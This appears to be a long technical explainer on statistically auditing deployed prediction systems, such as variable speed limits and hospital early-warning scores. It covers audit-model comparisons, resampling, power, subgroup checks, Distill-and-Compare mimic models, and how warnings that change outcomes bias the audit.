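A system can be useful even if its *b* is near zero. For example, an exact copy of a good audit model would rank hours well but add nothing to the original. A negative *b* has several possible explanations, including that drivers avoided crashes by slowing down after the warnings.

When *b* is near zero, *c* also shows whether the audit model's predictions are too extreme. If *c* is 0.5, a twentyfold increase in the predicted odds corresponds to only about a 4.5-fold increase in the real odds. This usually means the audit model has fitted noise in its training data.

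If the auditor enters only yes-or-no warnings from the system and the audit model for the invented road, the regression gives *b* = 0.64 and *c* = 1.94. A warning from the system multiplies the odds of an incident by 1.9 (plausibly 1.1 to 3.2), and one from the audit model multiplies them by 7.0 (4.1 to 11.8). The system's warnings therefore seem to contain information that the audit model's don't. But the audit model's 1,000 warnings might include some hours at 3% risk and others at 20%, and the system may just warn more often in the riskier hours. Using the full log-odds would account for this. If the auditor refitted the regression with them and *b* fell to 0.2, with a plausible range from −0.4 to 0.8, there would be no clear evidence that the system adds anything, though it might.

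The relationship between the audit model's log-odds and the true log-odds may also be curved. If so, *b* can pick up the curvature, which is easy to mistake for extra information. Adding the square of the audit model's log-odds as a term is a simple check.

The regression can't separate the contributions of the system's score and the audit model's prediction when the two are nearly identical. For example, *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* describes a study of 100 surgical patients in which the Hypotension Prediction Index and current blood pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99. With both in one regression, *b* and *c* would have very wide ranges, and neither would mean much alone. The correlation would be the finding to report, since it suggests that the index ranks moments by risk almost exactly as a plain pressure reading does.

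### Readings that aren't independent

Because neighbouring sensor readings are similar, random splits are misleading and the data contain far less information than the same number of independent readings would. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) covers more than five million predictions from only 13,737 patients, an average of over 360 per patient.

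The exact test has the same weakness, because it assumes that the 22 incidents on the invented road were unrelated. Suppose five of the 16 that only the audit model caught happened on one icy morning. Those five may amount to one correct prediction about that morning. Counting them as one incident changes the split from 16–6 to 12–6, and *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.24.

The usual remedy is to resample whole days. The auditor draws days at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and keeps every road-segment hour from each day drawn. The auditor then resets the audit model's threshold so that it again gives as many warnings as the system, and recalculates the difference in incidents caught. The auditor repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the plausible range. Ranges for the regression's *b* and *c* also need to be calculated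 by resampling whole days.

Resampling by day doesn't help if the results depend on a few places, such as one junction where the radar is faulty. The auditor should also resample by stretch of road and report the wider of the two ranges. Both methods need a fair number of days or stretches to draw from. With 15 mornings, as in the camera data from Interstate 24, the range itself would be rough.

Edelson and colleagues instead picked one reading at random from each hospital stay and repeated this 100 times. This keeps long stays from dominating, but it also gives a two-day stay the same weight as a three-week one. An auditor who cares about the burden of alerts on staff would want the long stay to count for more.

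An implausibly narrow range is a warning sign in other people's audits. Rellum and colleagues give a range of 55.4% to 55.8% for the share of pop-up alerts that were right. Their data contained 448 episodes of low blood pressure, which implies about 800 pop-ups. Even if every pop-up were independent, the range should be about 52% to 59%. They resampled the data 2,000 times, and the published range probably shows the precision of the average over those repetitions, so more repetitions would narrow it further without adding any patients.

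### How many incidents an audit needs

The power of the comparison depends on the number of incidents that only one side catches. Let *π* be the audit model's true share of them. To have an 80% chance of reaching *p* < 0.05, the auditor needs roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 + 0.84\times 2\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\right)^2}{(2\pi-1)^2}$$

such incidents. If the true split is 16 to 6, then *π* is 0.73 and *n* is about 36. On the invented road, only 22% of incidents fall into this group, so the auditor needs about 160 incidents in total. With 100, the chance of reaching *p* < 0.05 was only about 40%, even if the audit model really was that much better.

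The table assumes the same 22% throughout. The last column uses the roughly 42 crashes a month in Interstate 24's log.

| True lead per 100 incidents | Split of the 22 | Incidents needed | Time on Interstate 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.5 to 3.5 | 65 | 6–7 weeks |
| 10 | 16 to 6 | 160 | 4 months |
| 5 | 13.5 to 8.5 | 680 | 16 months |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of incidents needed. The formula is approximate, and the exact test requires somewhat more incidents, as does a dataset in which incidents cluster on the same days. Collecting more hours without incidents doesn't help, so an audit with ten million hours and 30 incidents still has very little power to detect a lead of this size.

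An operator could also change the software several times in sixteen months. An auditor who expects a small difference may do better to add roads that run the same version, or to decide in advance that a lead of five incidents in 100 is too small to matter.

### Checks within subgroups

A result for the whole road can hide opposite results in different conditions. Suppose the split of 16 to 6 on the invented road consists of 15 to 2 in dry weather and 1 to 4 in rain. The system may then be better than the audit model in rain, but the five wet incidents alone can't establish this, since a split of 1 to 4 has a *p* of 0.38. The auditor can test whether weather matters by comparing the wet and dry splits directly, and an exact test of the difference gives a *p* of about 0.01. Finding a significant result in only one subgroup wouldn't be enough to show that weather matters, because the other subgroup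 may just be smaller.

In Connecticut, the Rothman Index and the National Early Warning Score had equal AUCs overall, but their AUCs differed at some hospitals. The Rothman Index's AUC was slightly higher at the second-largest hospital (0.852 versus 0.848) and clearly lower at one of the smallest (0.746 versus 0.784), so a hospital choosing between them would want its own figures.

The auditor should use the same threshold in every subgroup, because that is what drivers or patients experience. Comparisons of the system's results between subgroups must then account for differences in base rates. In the fairness check in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures by age, sex, race or ethnicity. By contrast, Byrd and colleagues found that their index performed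 worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Comparing the system with the audit model within one subgroup avoids the base-rate problem, because both are tested on the same cases.

Small subgroups remain the main difficulty. If 20 of the 100 incidents involved lorries, the system and the audit model would probably differ on four or five of them. Even if they differed on four and the audit model caught all four, *p* would be 0.125. The auditor should publish the counts and not write that there was "no difference".

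### The closest published audits

No published audit of a road system seems to combine an independent model, logged recommendations and later outcomes. The tests in Florida and Missouri had no independent model, and the blood pressure study used fixed thresholds and simple extrapolation instead of a trained model. Hospital studies come closer, but the systems they cover use patients' records, including vital signs and laboratory tests, rather than a live sensor feed alone.

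Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) give the most complete example in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. Their hospital system, at the University of Michigan, had access to the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial score whose workings are secret. They trained their own model on 131,546 hospital stays from 2014 to 2018, setting some aside for tuning. They compared it with the Epic scores on 21,740 stays from 2019, keeping each patient in only one of the datasets. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. They discarded all readings from the last 30 minutes before the event.

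The Epic index produced a score every 15 minutes, while the Michigan model produced one whenever new data arrived. Cummings and colleagues paired each Epic score with the latest earlier score from their Michigan model, so that any advantage in timing went to Epic. Across individual readings, the Michigan model's AUC was 0.819 and the Epic index's was 0.763. Resampling whole hospital stays gave a plausible range of 0.044 to 0.068 for the difference. They then checked whether the Michigan model did better only because it used the exact amount of oxygen a patient was receiving. When they replaced the amount with a yes or no, it still performed better than the Epic index.

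They then tested the Epic index and their own model on 607 stays of patients with COVID-19. They took the alert threshold for the Epic index from an earlier study and set their own model's threshold in several ways. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published rates.

| Score and threshold | Patients flagged | Deteriorations caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
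| Epic index | 96 | 56 | 58% |
| Michigan model, same sensitivity | 82 | 56 | 68% |
| Michigan model, same false-alarm rate | 117 | 77 | 66% |
| Michigan model, same share of correct alerts | 170 | 99 | 58% |

In the last row, the Michigan model caught almost twice as many deteriorations as the Epic index, but it also flagged nearly twice as many patients. With the same 96 alerts as the Epic index, it would have caught between 56 and 77 deteriorations. That is probably still a real advantage, but a smaller one than in the last row.

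The Michigan model had an advantage because its own developers ran the comparison and had trained it on almost exactly the outcome they used to judge both scores. Epic had trained its index on a similar outcome that covered resuscitation but not ventilator use.

The Yale New Haven study has the same three parts on a larger scale. It compared recorded Epic and Rothman scores with eCART, a model trained on 901,491 admissions, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. At the lower of two alert thresholds, eCART flagged 47,710 fewer patients than the Epic index and caught 304 more deteriorations. At the higher threshold, it caught 3,744 more but also flagged 8,686 more patients, which makes the size of its advantage harder to judge. This study wasn't disinterested either, since its authors' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART.

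Neither hospital study reports how many deteriorations each score caught that the other missed. The exact test needs those counts, and they can't be worked out from the totals. eCART would lead by 304 if it caught everything the Epic index did and 304 more, in which case a hospital could drop the Epic index without losing any detections. It would also lead by 304 if it caught 3,004 deteriorations that the Epic index missed, and the Epic index caught 2,700 that eCART missed. A hospital that dropped the Epic index would then miss those 2,700.

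## Finding which inputs the system weighs differently from the outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare*, a 2018 paper by Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana, Giles Hooker and Yin Lou, describes a way to find which inputs are behind a system's errors. The auditor trains two readable models of the same kind, a mimic model that reproduces the system's scores and an audit model that predicts outcomes. Subtracting an input's effect in one model from its effect in the other shows where the system gives that input more or less weight than the outcomes justify. A road controller, for example, might react too little to rain and still do well overall because it rarely rains, so counting missed crashes wouldn't show the auditor that rain is behind the errors.

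### How the method works

The auditor needs a set of cases with the system's score, the outcome, and as many of the system's inputs as possible, but doesn't need to query the system. Let $S_t$ be the system's score in case *t* and $\hat{S}_t$ the mimic model's estimate of it. Training the mimic model means minimizing the average squared error over all *T* cases:

$$L_{\text{mimic}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_t-\hat{S}_t\right)^2$$

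For the audit model, let $O_t$ be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and let $p_t$ be the predicted probability. Training minimizes the log loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something that happens:

$$L_{\text{audit}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[O_t\log p_t+(1-O_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

Both models have the same additive form:

$$f(x) = h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

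Here $h_0$ is a constant, and $h_i$ is a curve that shows how much each value of input *i* adds to the result. The terms $h_{ij}$ cover pairs of inputs, such as rain combined with high speed. Because each model is a sum, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for rain from the other's, which isn't possible with two neural networks.

The two models should also use the same inputs and cases. Average speed and variation in speed often change together, and two different kinds of model might divide the joint effect of these inputs differently even if they predicted the same thing.

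The scores may need rescaling first. For example, a score that Chicago's police used was barely related to the actual risk below 350 points, but above that the risk rose steeply with the score. The researchers fitted a rising curve to convert such scores into the log-odds of the outcome, then trained the mimic model on the converted scores. This step also removes any overall error in the score, so a system that doubled everybody's odds would show no difference from the outcomes. The method can therefore find only inputs that have too much or too little weight relative to the rest.

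The table shows what the result might look like for an invented road system, in log-odds.

| Condition | Mimic model | Audit model | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 | −1.0 to −0.4 |
| Darkness | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 to +0.4 |
| Large variation in speed | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 to +0.2 |

In this example, the system's score rises in rain as if the odds of a crash were 22% higher, but they are about 150% higher. The data show no clear error for the other two conditions.

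To get the ranges, the researchers split the data at random many times, trained both models on each split, and measured how much the difference varied:

$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = \text{Var}(\text{mimic})+\text{Var}(\text{audit})-2\,\text{Cov}(\text{mimic},\text{audit})$$

Training both models on the same cases helps because quirks of the sample that push both curves the same way cancel out in the difference between them. Each range covers a single value of an input, so when a curve spans many values, at least one range will probably exclude zero by chance.

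These ranges are hard to get right. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary bootstrap ranges for additive models of this kind on artificial data. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% to 51% of the time. The paper's own method comes close to 95%, but its ranges are five to seven times as wide. The method doesn't yet handle yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor could use it for a mimic model of a continuous score but not for a model of crashes. *Distill-and-Compare* uses a different procedure and describes it as likely to give ranges that are too wide rather than too narrow. With sensor data, the auditor should still split by whole days.

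### Checks on scores with known inputs

The researchers first tried the method on a simple score that predicts whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The score gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. The researchers calculated it for 126,457 stops and trained a mimic model with 40 inputs. The mimic model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other inputs a weight of zero. This was an easy test, since the score contains no noise and an ordinary linear model did just as well.

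Chicago's score ran from 0 to 500 and estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 pieces of information about each person and said that the score used only eight. The mimic model's curves were flat only for the eight unused inputs, which included race and sex. The audit model gave weight to these inputs, so they contained information about shootings that the police had left out of the score.

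In both tests the researchers had every input the score used. If some had been missing, the score could have appeared to use inputs that were only correlated with the missing ones.

### What the comparison found for COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The researchers used records that the news organization ProPublica had obtained on fewer than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida.

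| Input | COMPAS compared with recorded reoffending |
|---|---|
| Number of earlier offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | Score too low |
| Age over 70 | Different, but based on very few people |
| Race | Score too high for African Americans and too low for white people |
| Sex | Score too high for women and too low for men |

Fewer than 35 of the people (0.5%) were over 70. The result for race also depends on the outcome records, which may themselves reflect discrimination.

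Lending Club, an online lender, rated the loans it arranged. The researchers studied its loans from 2007 to 2011 and found that having a mortgage raised a borrower's risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than it did later. The lender's ratings changed much less between the two periods. The researchers suggested that the lender was slow to update its model. But their audit model learned from defaults that happened after the lender rated the loans, so hindsight may explain some of the gap.

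### Testing for inputs the auditor lacks

Suppose a road system has a camera that detects debris, and the auditor has only the radar data. When there is debris, the system's score will be higher than the mimic model predicts, and crashes will be more common than the audit model predicts. The two models' errors will therefore be correlated. *Distill-and-Compare* uses this correlation to test for missing inputs. For COMPAS it was between 0.10 and 0.13, which suggests that the ProPublica data lack something important. For the other three scores it was between 0.00 and 0.03.

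A correlation near zero is less reassuring when the outcome is rare. Suppose crashes occur in 1% of hours, and debris is present in 2% of hours and makes a crash five times as likely. Even if debris explained all of the mimic model's errors, the correlation would be only about 0.05, because whether a crash happens in a given hour depends mostly on chance. The test can also give a false alarm if both models are too simple in the same way. This probably wasn't the problem with COMPAS, because random forests, which can represent much more complicated relationships, reproduced the score no better.

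Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a stricter test that doesn't depend on the form of any model. They designed it for human experts, but an auditor could apply it to a road system as follows:

1. Pair up hours with nearly identical radar readings.
2. Swap the system's two scores within each pair at random, and repeat this many times.
3. Count how often the swapped scores fit the crashes at least as well as the real ones.

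If the swapped scores rarely fit as well, the system probably had information that isn't in the readings. Alur and colleagues found that emergency doctors had such information about patients with internal bleeding, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

Close matches are hard to find when each case has dozens of sensor readings. The test is also harder to interpret if the recommendation affects the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers' actions. In that setting, a link between advice and later results might mean that the adviser knew something about the student, or that the advice helped.

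Software allows a simpler check that needs no outcomes. If the system has no random element, but the same version gives different outputs for identical logged inputs, the log must be incomplete.

### Why a poor mimic limits the conclusions

The COMPAS mimic model was typically wrong by two points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is 22% of the scale's range, compared with about 8% for Lending Club and 3% for Chicago. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which also suggests that inputs are missing.

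In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) criticized *Distill-and-Compare* because its mimic model lacks some of COMPAS's inputs. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items, and the available data contain none of the 12 about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse. If age is correlated with those answers, the mimic model will attribute some of their effect to age.

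Comparing two models gives some protection against this, because the audit model lacks the same inputs. Let *s* be the system's weight on a recorded input and *o* the weight that the outcomes justify. Let $s_m$ and $o_m$ be the same quantities for a missing input, and let *δ* be the amount by which the missing input rises with each unit of the recorded one. In a linear model,

$$\text{apparent difference} = (s-o)+\delta\,(s_m-o_m)$$

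If the system weighs the missing input correctly, the last term is zero. If it doesn't, the comparison attributes the error to other inputs that are correlated with the missing one. Suppose a score adds 1.0 to the log-odds for unemployment when only 0.4 is justified, and women in the data are 30 percentage points more likely to be unemployed than similar men. The comparison would then show the score overstating women's risk by 0.18 in log-odds, even if the score ignored sex completely. The overstatement would be real, but it would come from the weight on unemployment, so removing sex from the formula wouldn't fix it. Similarly, the COMPAS results can show that the score is too high for women with a given record, but not that COMPAS uses sex.

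Rudin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking at the lowest score at each age, which they assumed belonged to someone with no other risk factors. The lowest scores followed a curve, although the documentation describes a straight line. After subtracting the curve, they found that adding race improved predictions of the rest of the general score by less than 3%, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a modest difference between group averages can have little effect on overall accuracy. Nobody outside the company can check either result against the formula.

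A mimic model can also closely match the system's predictions and still omit what makes the system accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and a linear model to mimic it. The mimic model explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs explained 78%. This result comes from one network and one dataset, so the gap may often be smaller. An auditor can check for such a gap by comparing how well the mimic model and the system's real score predict the outcome. If the mimic model does much worse, the differences between its curves and the audit model's may be due to the mimicry rather than the system.

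The auditor's findings can also depend on the choice of model, because models of nearly equal accuracy can support conflicting claims about which inputs matter. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far somebody could exploit this by picking a model that supports the claim they want. The auditor should report only the differences that appear in nearly all refits, as with criticisms of particular decisions.

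### Reproducing a system's output without outcomes

Auditors who can query a system can build much better mimic models, because they can change one input while holding the others fixed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra do this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They had planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models and left eight others unaltered. GPT-6 Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws, and its mimic models explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the predictions. However, most of the flaws were large, the instructions named the three types of problem to look for, and a script written for the task found all 24.

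The AI was much less successful at learning about patients. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random. The models had learned a good deal of noise, so an accurate description of them includes relationships that don't hold in new patients.

The same limit applies to a large recent audit of road-safety software. The International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP), whose rating model is used in more than 140 countries, offers a tool called ViDA that estimates yearly deaths and serious injuries on each 100-metre segment of road. In *Auditing iRAP’s ViDA Risk Engine*, Hassani, Abramović and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce these estimates for 147,466 segments in eight European countries and tested them on held-out roads.

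| Inputs | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Road features, traffic, speed and survey identity | 92% |
| The same without survey identity | 88% |
| Road features only, without traffic, speed or survey identity | About 44% |

Survey identity probably helps because it stands in for calibration settings that ViDA doesn't export. The drop in the last row shows how heavily ViDA's estimates depend on traffic and speed. An operator could use such results to check whether the software behaves as its manual describes.

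But this audit uses only the mimic half of *Distill-and-Compare*. If ViDA gave no weight to a real hazard, a good mimic model would give it no weight either, and the 92% would be just as high. ViDA scales its total for each project or network to match recorded or estimated deaths, so the total will look right even if the software assigns the risk to the wrong segments. Hassani and colleagues state that their results don't validate ViDA against observed crashes.

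Hassani and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how six kinds of upgrade, such as wider shoulders and street lighting, relate to ViDA's estimated risk. They compared the upgrades these estimates supported with iRAP's recommendations at 321 high-risk segments. The two sets of recommendations matched on 70% of decisions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. At many places where only iRAP recommended an upgrade, the model associated it with no benefit or a slightly higher risk. Under iRAP's rules these upgrades reduce risk, so Hassani and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may reflect other differences between the roads. An auditor who could edit ViDA's inputs could test this by changing only the shoulder width on one segment and recalculating the risk.

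To check whether ViDA weighs road features correctly, an auditor would have to train a second model on recorded crashes for the same segments and subtract its curves from the mimic model's. Hassani and colleagues note that this would require crash records and traffic data that match across all the surveys. Crashes on any one 100-metre segment are also rare, so the auditor might have to combine segments into longer stretches. The auditor would also have to refit the mimic model, because iRAP released a new version of its rating model in May 2026 that treats pedestrians and cyclists differently, according to ETSC's *iRAP launches updated Star Rating model for road infrastructure safety* (2026).

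## Allowing for warnings that change the outcome

In a hypothetical example, a system warns drivers on a road during 1,000 of 2,000 hours. Without the warnings, incidents would have occurred in 8% of the warned hours and 4% of the others, so the system is good at identifying dangerous hours. The warnings also make drivers slow down, which prevents half of the incidents in the warned hours.

| | Hours | Incidents if there were no warnings | Incidents recorded |
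|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,000 | 80 | 40 |
| No warning | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

The recorded rate is 4% in both groups, so the system's AUC is 0.5, and an auditor who trusted the records would conclude that it warns at random. If the warnings had prevented 60% of the incidents, the rate after a warning would have been 3.2%, and the system would have looked worse than random.

An audit model won't expose the error if the auditor trains it on the same records. Suppose the system warns whenever speeds vary widely. In the records, incidents are no more frequent in those hours than in others, so the audit model learns to ignore the variation and predicts a 4% risk in every hour. Its predictions then seem to confirm that the warnings were pointless. If the operator switched the signs off as a result, the next 2,000 hours with widely varying speeds would have 40 more incidents.

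Warnings from other systems can distort the records too. A sepsis alarm may lead to treatment that also prevents a cardiac arrest that a different system had predicted. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* quotes a researcher, Vaid, who wants health systems to record which patients a prediction has affected. An auditor would need that record for every prediction system in the hospital.

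People's actions can also make a system look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital starts giving radiotherapy only to the dying cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping most. They die sooner, and the model still ranks patients well.

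Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can't fall after deployment if the treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook. If doctors instead give a helpful treatment to patients at high risk, the AUC falls. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. A falling AUC can therefore mean that a system is helping patients. They also show that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. For example, if the system predicts an 8% risk and 8% of those cases still end badly after doctors have acted on the prediction, their action made no difference.

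### When the outcome is missing

On the invented road, the auditor has an outcome for every hour, but the warnings changed some of those outcomes. This differs from the problem of selective labels, where some outcomes are missing, such as the test results of untested patients. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, make a similar distinction between systems that predict risk, which change whom doctors treat, and systems that diagnose disease, which change whom doctors check for the disease.

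The two problems often bias an audit in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital can confirm an infection only with a blood test. Nurses test all 100 patients a system flags and none of the other 900, and they find 20 infections. If the database stores a missing test as "no infection", the system's sensitivity appears to be 100%. Better records can fix this. If the hospital tested a random 90 of the 900 unflagged patients and found three infections, the auditor could estimate that the system had missed about 30, for a sensitivity of 40%. In the road example, even perfect records would still show 40 incidents in each group.

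Some decisions prevent the predicted outcome and also hide whether it would have happened. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and nobody learns whether that defendant would have missed it if released. The bail records that Kleinberg and colleagues studied lacked this information for every defendant whom judges detained.

### Records from before deployment

The system's warnings could not have changed crashes that happened before it existed. If the operator still has sensor data from that time, it can run the system's software on them to find out when the system would have warned. The auditor can then compare those warnings with the crashes. This works only if the old data resemble what the system receives now and the relationship between traffic and crashes hasn't changed much since.

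The developers of the speed limit system on Interstate 24 did this for the year before the signs went live. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* calls a sign active when it shows less than the maximum limit. For crashes in the year after the launch, the developers looked up whether the nearest sign was active. For crashes in the year before, they ran an algorithm on the old radar data to find whether the nearest sign would have been active. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

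| Crashes a month | Year before | Year after | Change | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% | 1.5 |
| Sign inactive, or would have been | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% | 1.4 |
| Both | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% | 0.1 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% | 3.8 |

The *z* value compares the change with what chance alone would produce if crashes happened independently of one another (a Poisson model). Over a year, 18.4 and 15.8 crashes a month come to about 221 and 190, so

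$$z = \frac{221-190}{\sqrt{221+190}} \approx 1.5$$

A change this large in either direction would occur about one time in eight if the true crash rate had stayed the same. The usual standard is a *z* of about 2, so the 14% fall is within the range of chance, while the fall in secondary crashes is outside it.

The paper doesn't show the calculation behind its headline 26% reduction in the crash rate. The figure is probably the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, which assumes that crashes near active signs would also have risen by 12% if the signs had no effect. On that assumption, there would have been 20.7 crashes a month. There were 15.8, which is 23.5% fewer, so adding the percentages slightly overstates the effect. The plausible range for the 23.5% is about 2% to 41%. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS)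 with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) uses the 14% instead.

The larger figure may reflect how the developers sorted the crashes rather than any effect of the signs. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. If the sorting alone moved about three crashes a month from the active group to the inactive group, the table would look much the same even if the signs had no effect. This is possible because two different algorithms ran the signs during the second year, and either may have lowered the limits less readily than the one used on the old data. The rates are also per month, not per hour of active signs. If congestion was lighter in the second year, the signs would have been active for less time and fewer crashes would have fallen in the active group. An auditor could run one algorithm on both years' radar data and count its active hours in each, though the second year's data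 would still include the signs' effect on traffic.

The fall in secondary crashes is harder to dismiss, but the signs may not have caused all of it. The same project added lane control signs and cameras, and the federal summary reports that the average time to clear an incident fell from 333 to 267 minutes. Clearing incidents sooner leaves less time for a second crash. The summary also reports that primary crashes, a much larger set compared over longer periods, fell 7%, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it too comes from a before-and-after comparison.

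An auditor could also use the old data to test accuracy, which the developers didn't do. In the year before the signs, there were 18.4 crashes a month in conditions that would have activated a sign and 23.6 in other conditions. If signs would have been active 20% of the time, for example, crashes were about three times as frequent per hour in those conditions as in others. To calculate the actual ratio, the auditor would need only the number of hours when signs would have been active.

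### Open-loop running

Running a system open-loop means giving it live data while keeping its output from affecting anyone. This avoids the main weakness of old records, because the system and the road are current. Warnings don't change the outcomes as long as no one sees the system's output and no other system is issuing similar warnings.

Warnings from another system can also change the outcomes used in an audit. From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the AI on Interstate 24 ran in open loop, meaning drivers never saw its recommendations, while an older controller set the signs. Both controllers lower the speed limit when traffic slows, so if the older one's warnings prevented crashes, the AI would also have warned of many of those crashes. The AI would then have looked less accurate than it was.

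Operators may have more open-loop data than they realize. Each new version of the Interstate 24 software runs on live data for about a month before release, and an auditor could ask for those logs. But a month contains only about 42 logged crashes, and an earlier example needed 160 to detect a lead of ten per 100. Combining several months of tests would mix different versions of the software.

Hospitals can run a system in open loop on some wards and use it on others. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards. The system created an alert when it predicted that a patient would deteriorate, but it sent the alerts to staff for only one of two groups of patients. The study wasn't randomized, so a difference in outcomes between the groups might be due to the patients or the staff. But an auditor can measure the alerts'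 accuracy using only the group whose alerts weren't sent, so the groups don't need to be alike for that purpose.

### Withholding some warnings at random

Once a system is in use, the most reliable way to find out what would have happened without its warnings is to withhold some of them at random. On the invented road, suppose the operator withheld 200 of the 1,000 warnings. There would be about 16 incidents in those 200 hours (8%) and about 32 in the 800 hours when drivers saw the warning (4%). The 8% rate measures how dangerous the hours were without warnings, and the difference between 8% and 4% is the effect of the warnings. Because chance alone decides which warnings are withheld, the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about why some hours had a warning and others didn't.

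Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases such an experiment needs. Their version assigns the predictions themselves at random, so it can run before anyone has built a model. If *a* and *b* are the outcome rates in the two groups, the minimum number of cases in each is

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(a+b)-(a+b)^2}{2(a-b)^2}$$

For rates of 8% and 4%, *N* is about 271. An experiment of that size would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which an average result only just reaches significance. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about 550 cases. On a real motorway like the M1, where about one flagged half hour in 2,400 contains a crash, the operator would have to withhold over 110,000 warnings to detect a halving of the risk.

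For an audit, it makes more sense to randomize only the cases in which the system would issue a warning. Gower-Winter and Krempl's version would also send warnings to drivers in hours that the system predicts will be safe.

The design also has to fit how the warnings work. Signs on Interstate 24 stand half a mile apart, and the speed limit may drop by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. Withholding a warning from a single sign would often break this rule, and drivers would see the next sign within a minute anyway. The operator would have to randomize the whole road, perhaps one morning at a time, which would give only about 20 independent draws a month.

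The main objection to withholding warnings is ethical, since withholding 200 of them in the invented example leads to about eight extra incidents. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that this gets harder to justify once staff rely on a system and its use becomes the standard of care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a set of patients receives standard care whatever the model predicts, but this too can be difficult to put into practice. The objection is weaker when the harm is mild. Feng and colleagues use nausea after surgery as their example because hospitals may be willing to randomize treatment for it. An operator could also withhold only the warnings that barely reached the threshold, where the expected benefit is smallest, though the auditor would then learn nothing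 about the stronger ones.

Hospitals have randomized more serious alerts when a system was new. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert in the patient's record, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the typical time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Days alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. This is evidence that the alert and the message together did some good, but we can't tell from the trial how often the alert was false, because every patient in the comparison had sepsis.

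### Warnings that nobody acted on

Staff ignore some warnings even when no experiment withholds them. If they do so for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as a busy shift, the ignored warnings can be treated as randomly withheld. But staff often ignore a warning because the patient looks well. Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have a true average risk of 8%, and nurses ignore the alerts for 300 patients whose risk is only 3%. An auditor who looked only at the ignored alerts would conclude that the system had greatly overestimated the risk, even though the risk for the other 700 was about 10%.

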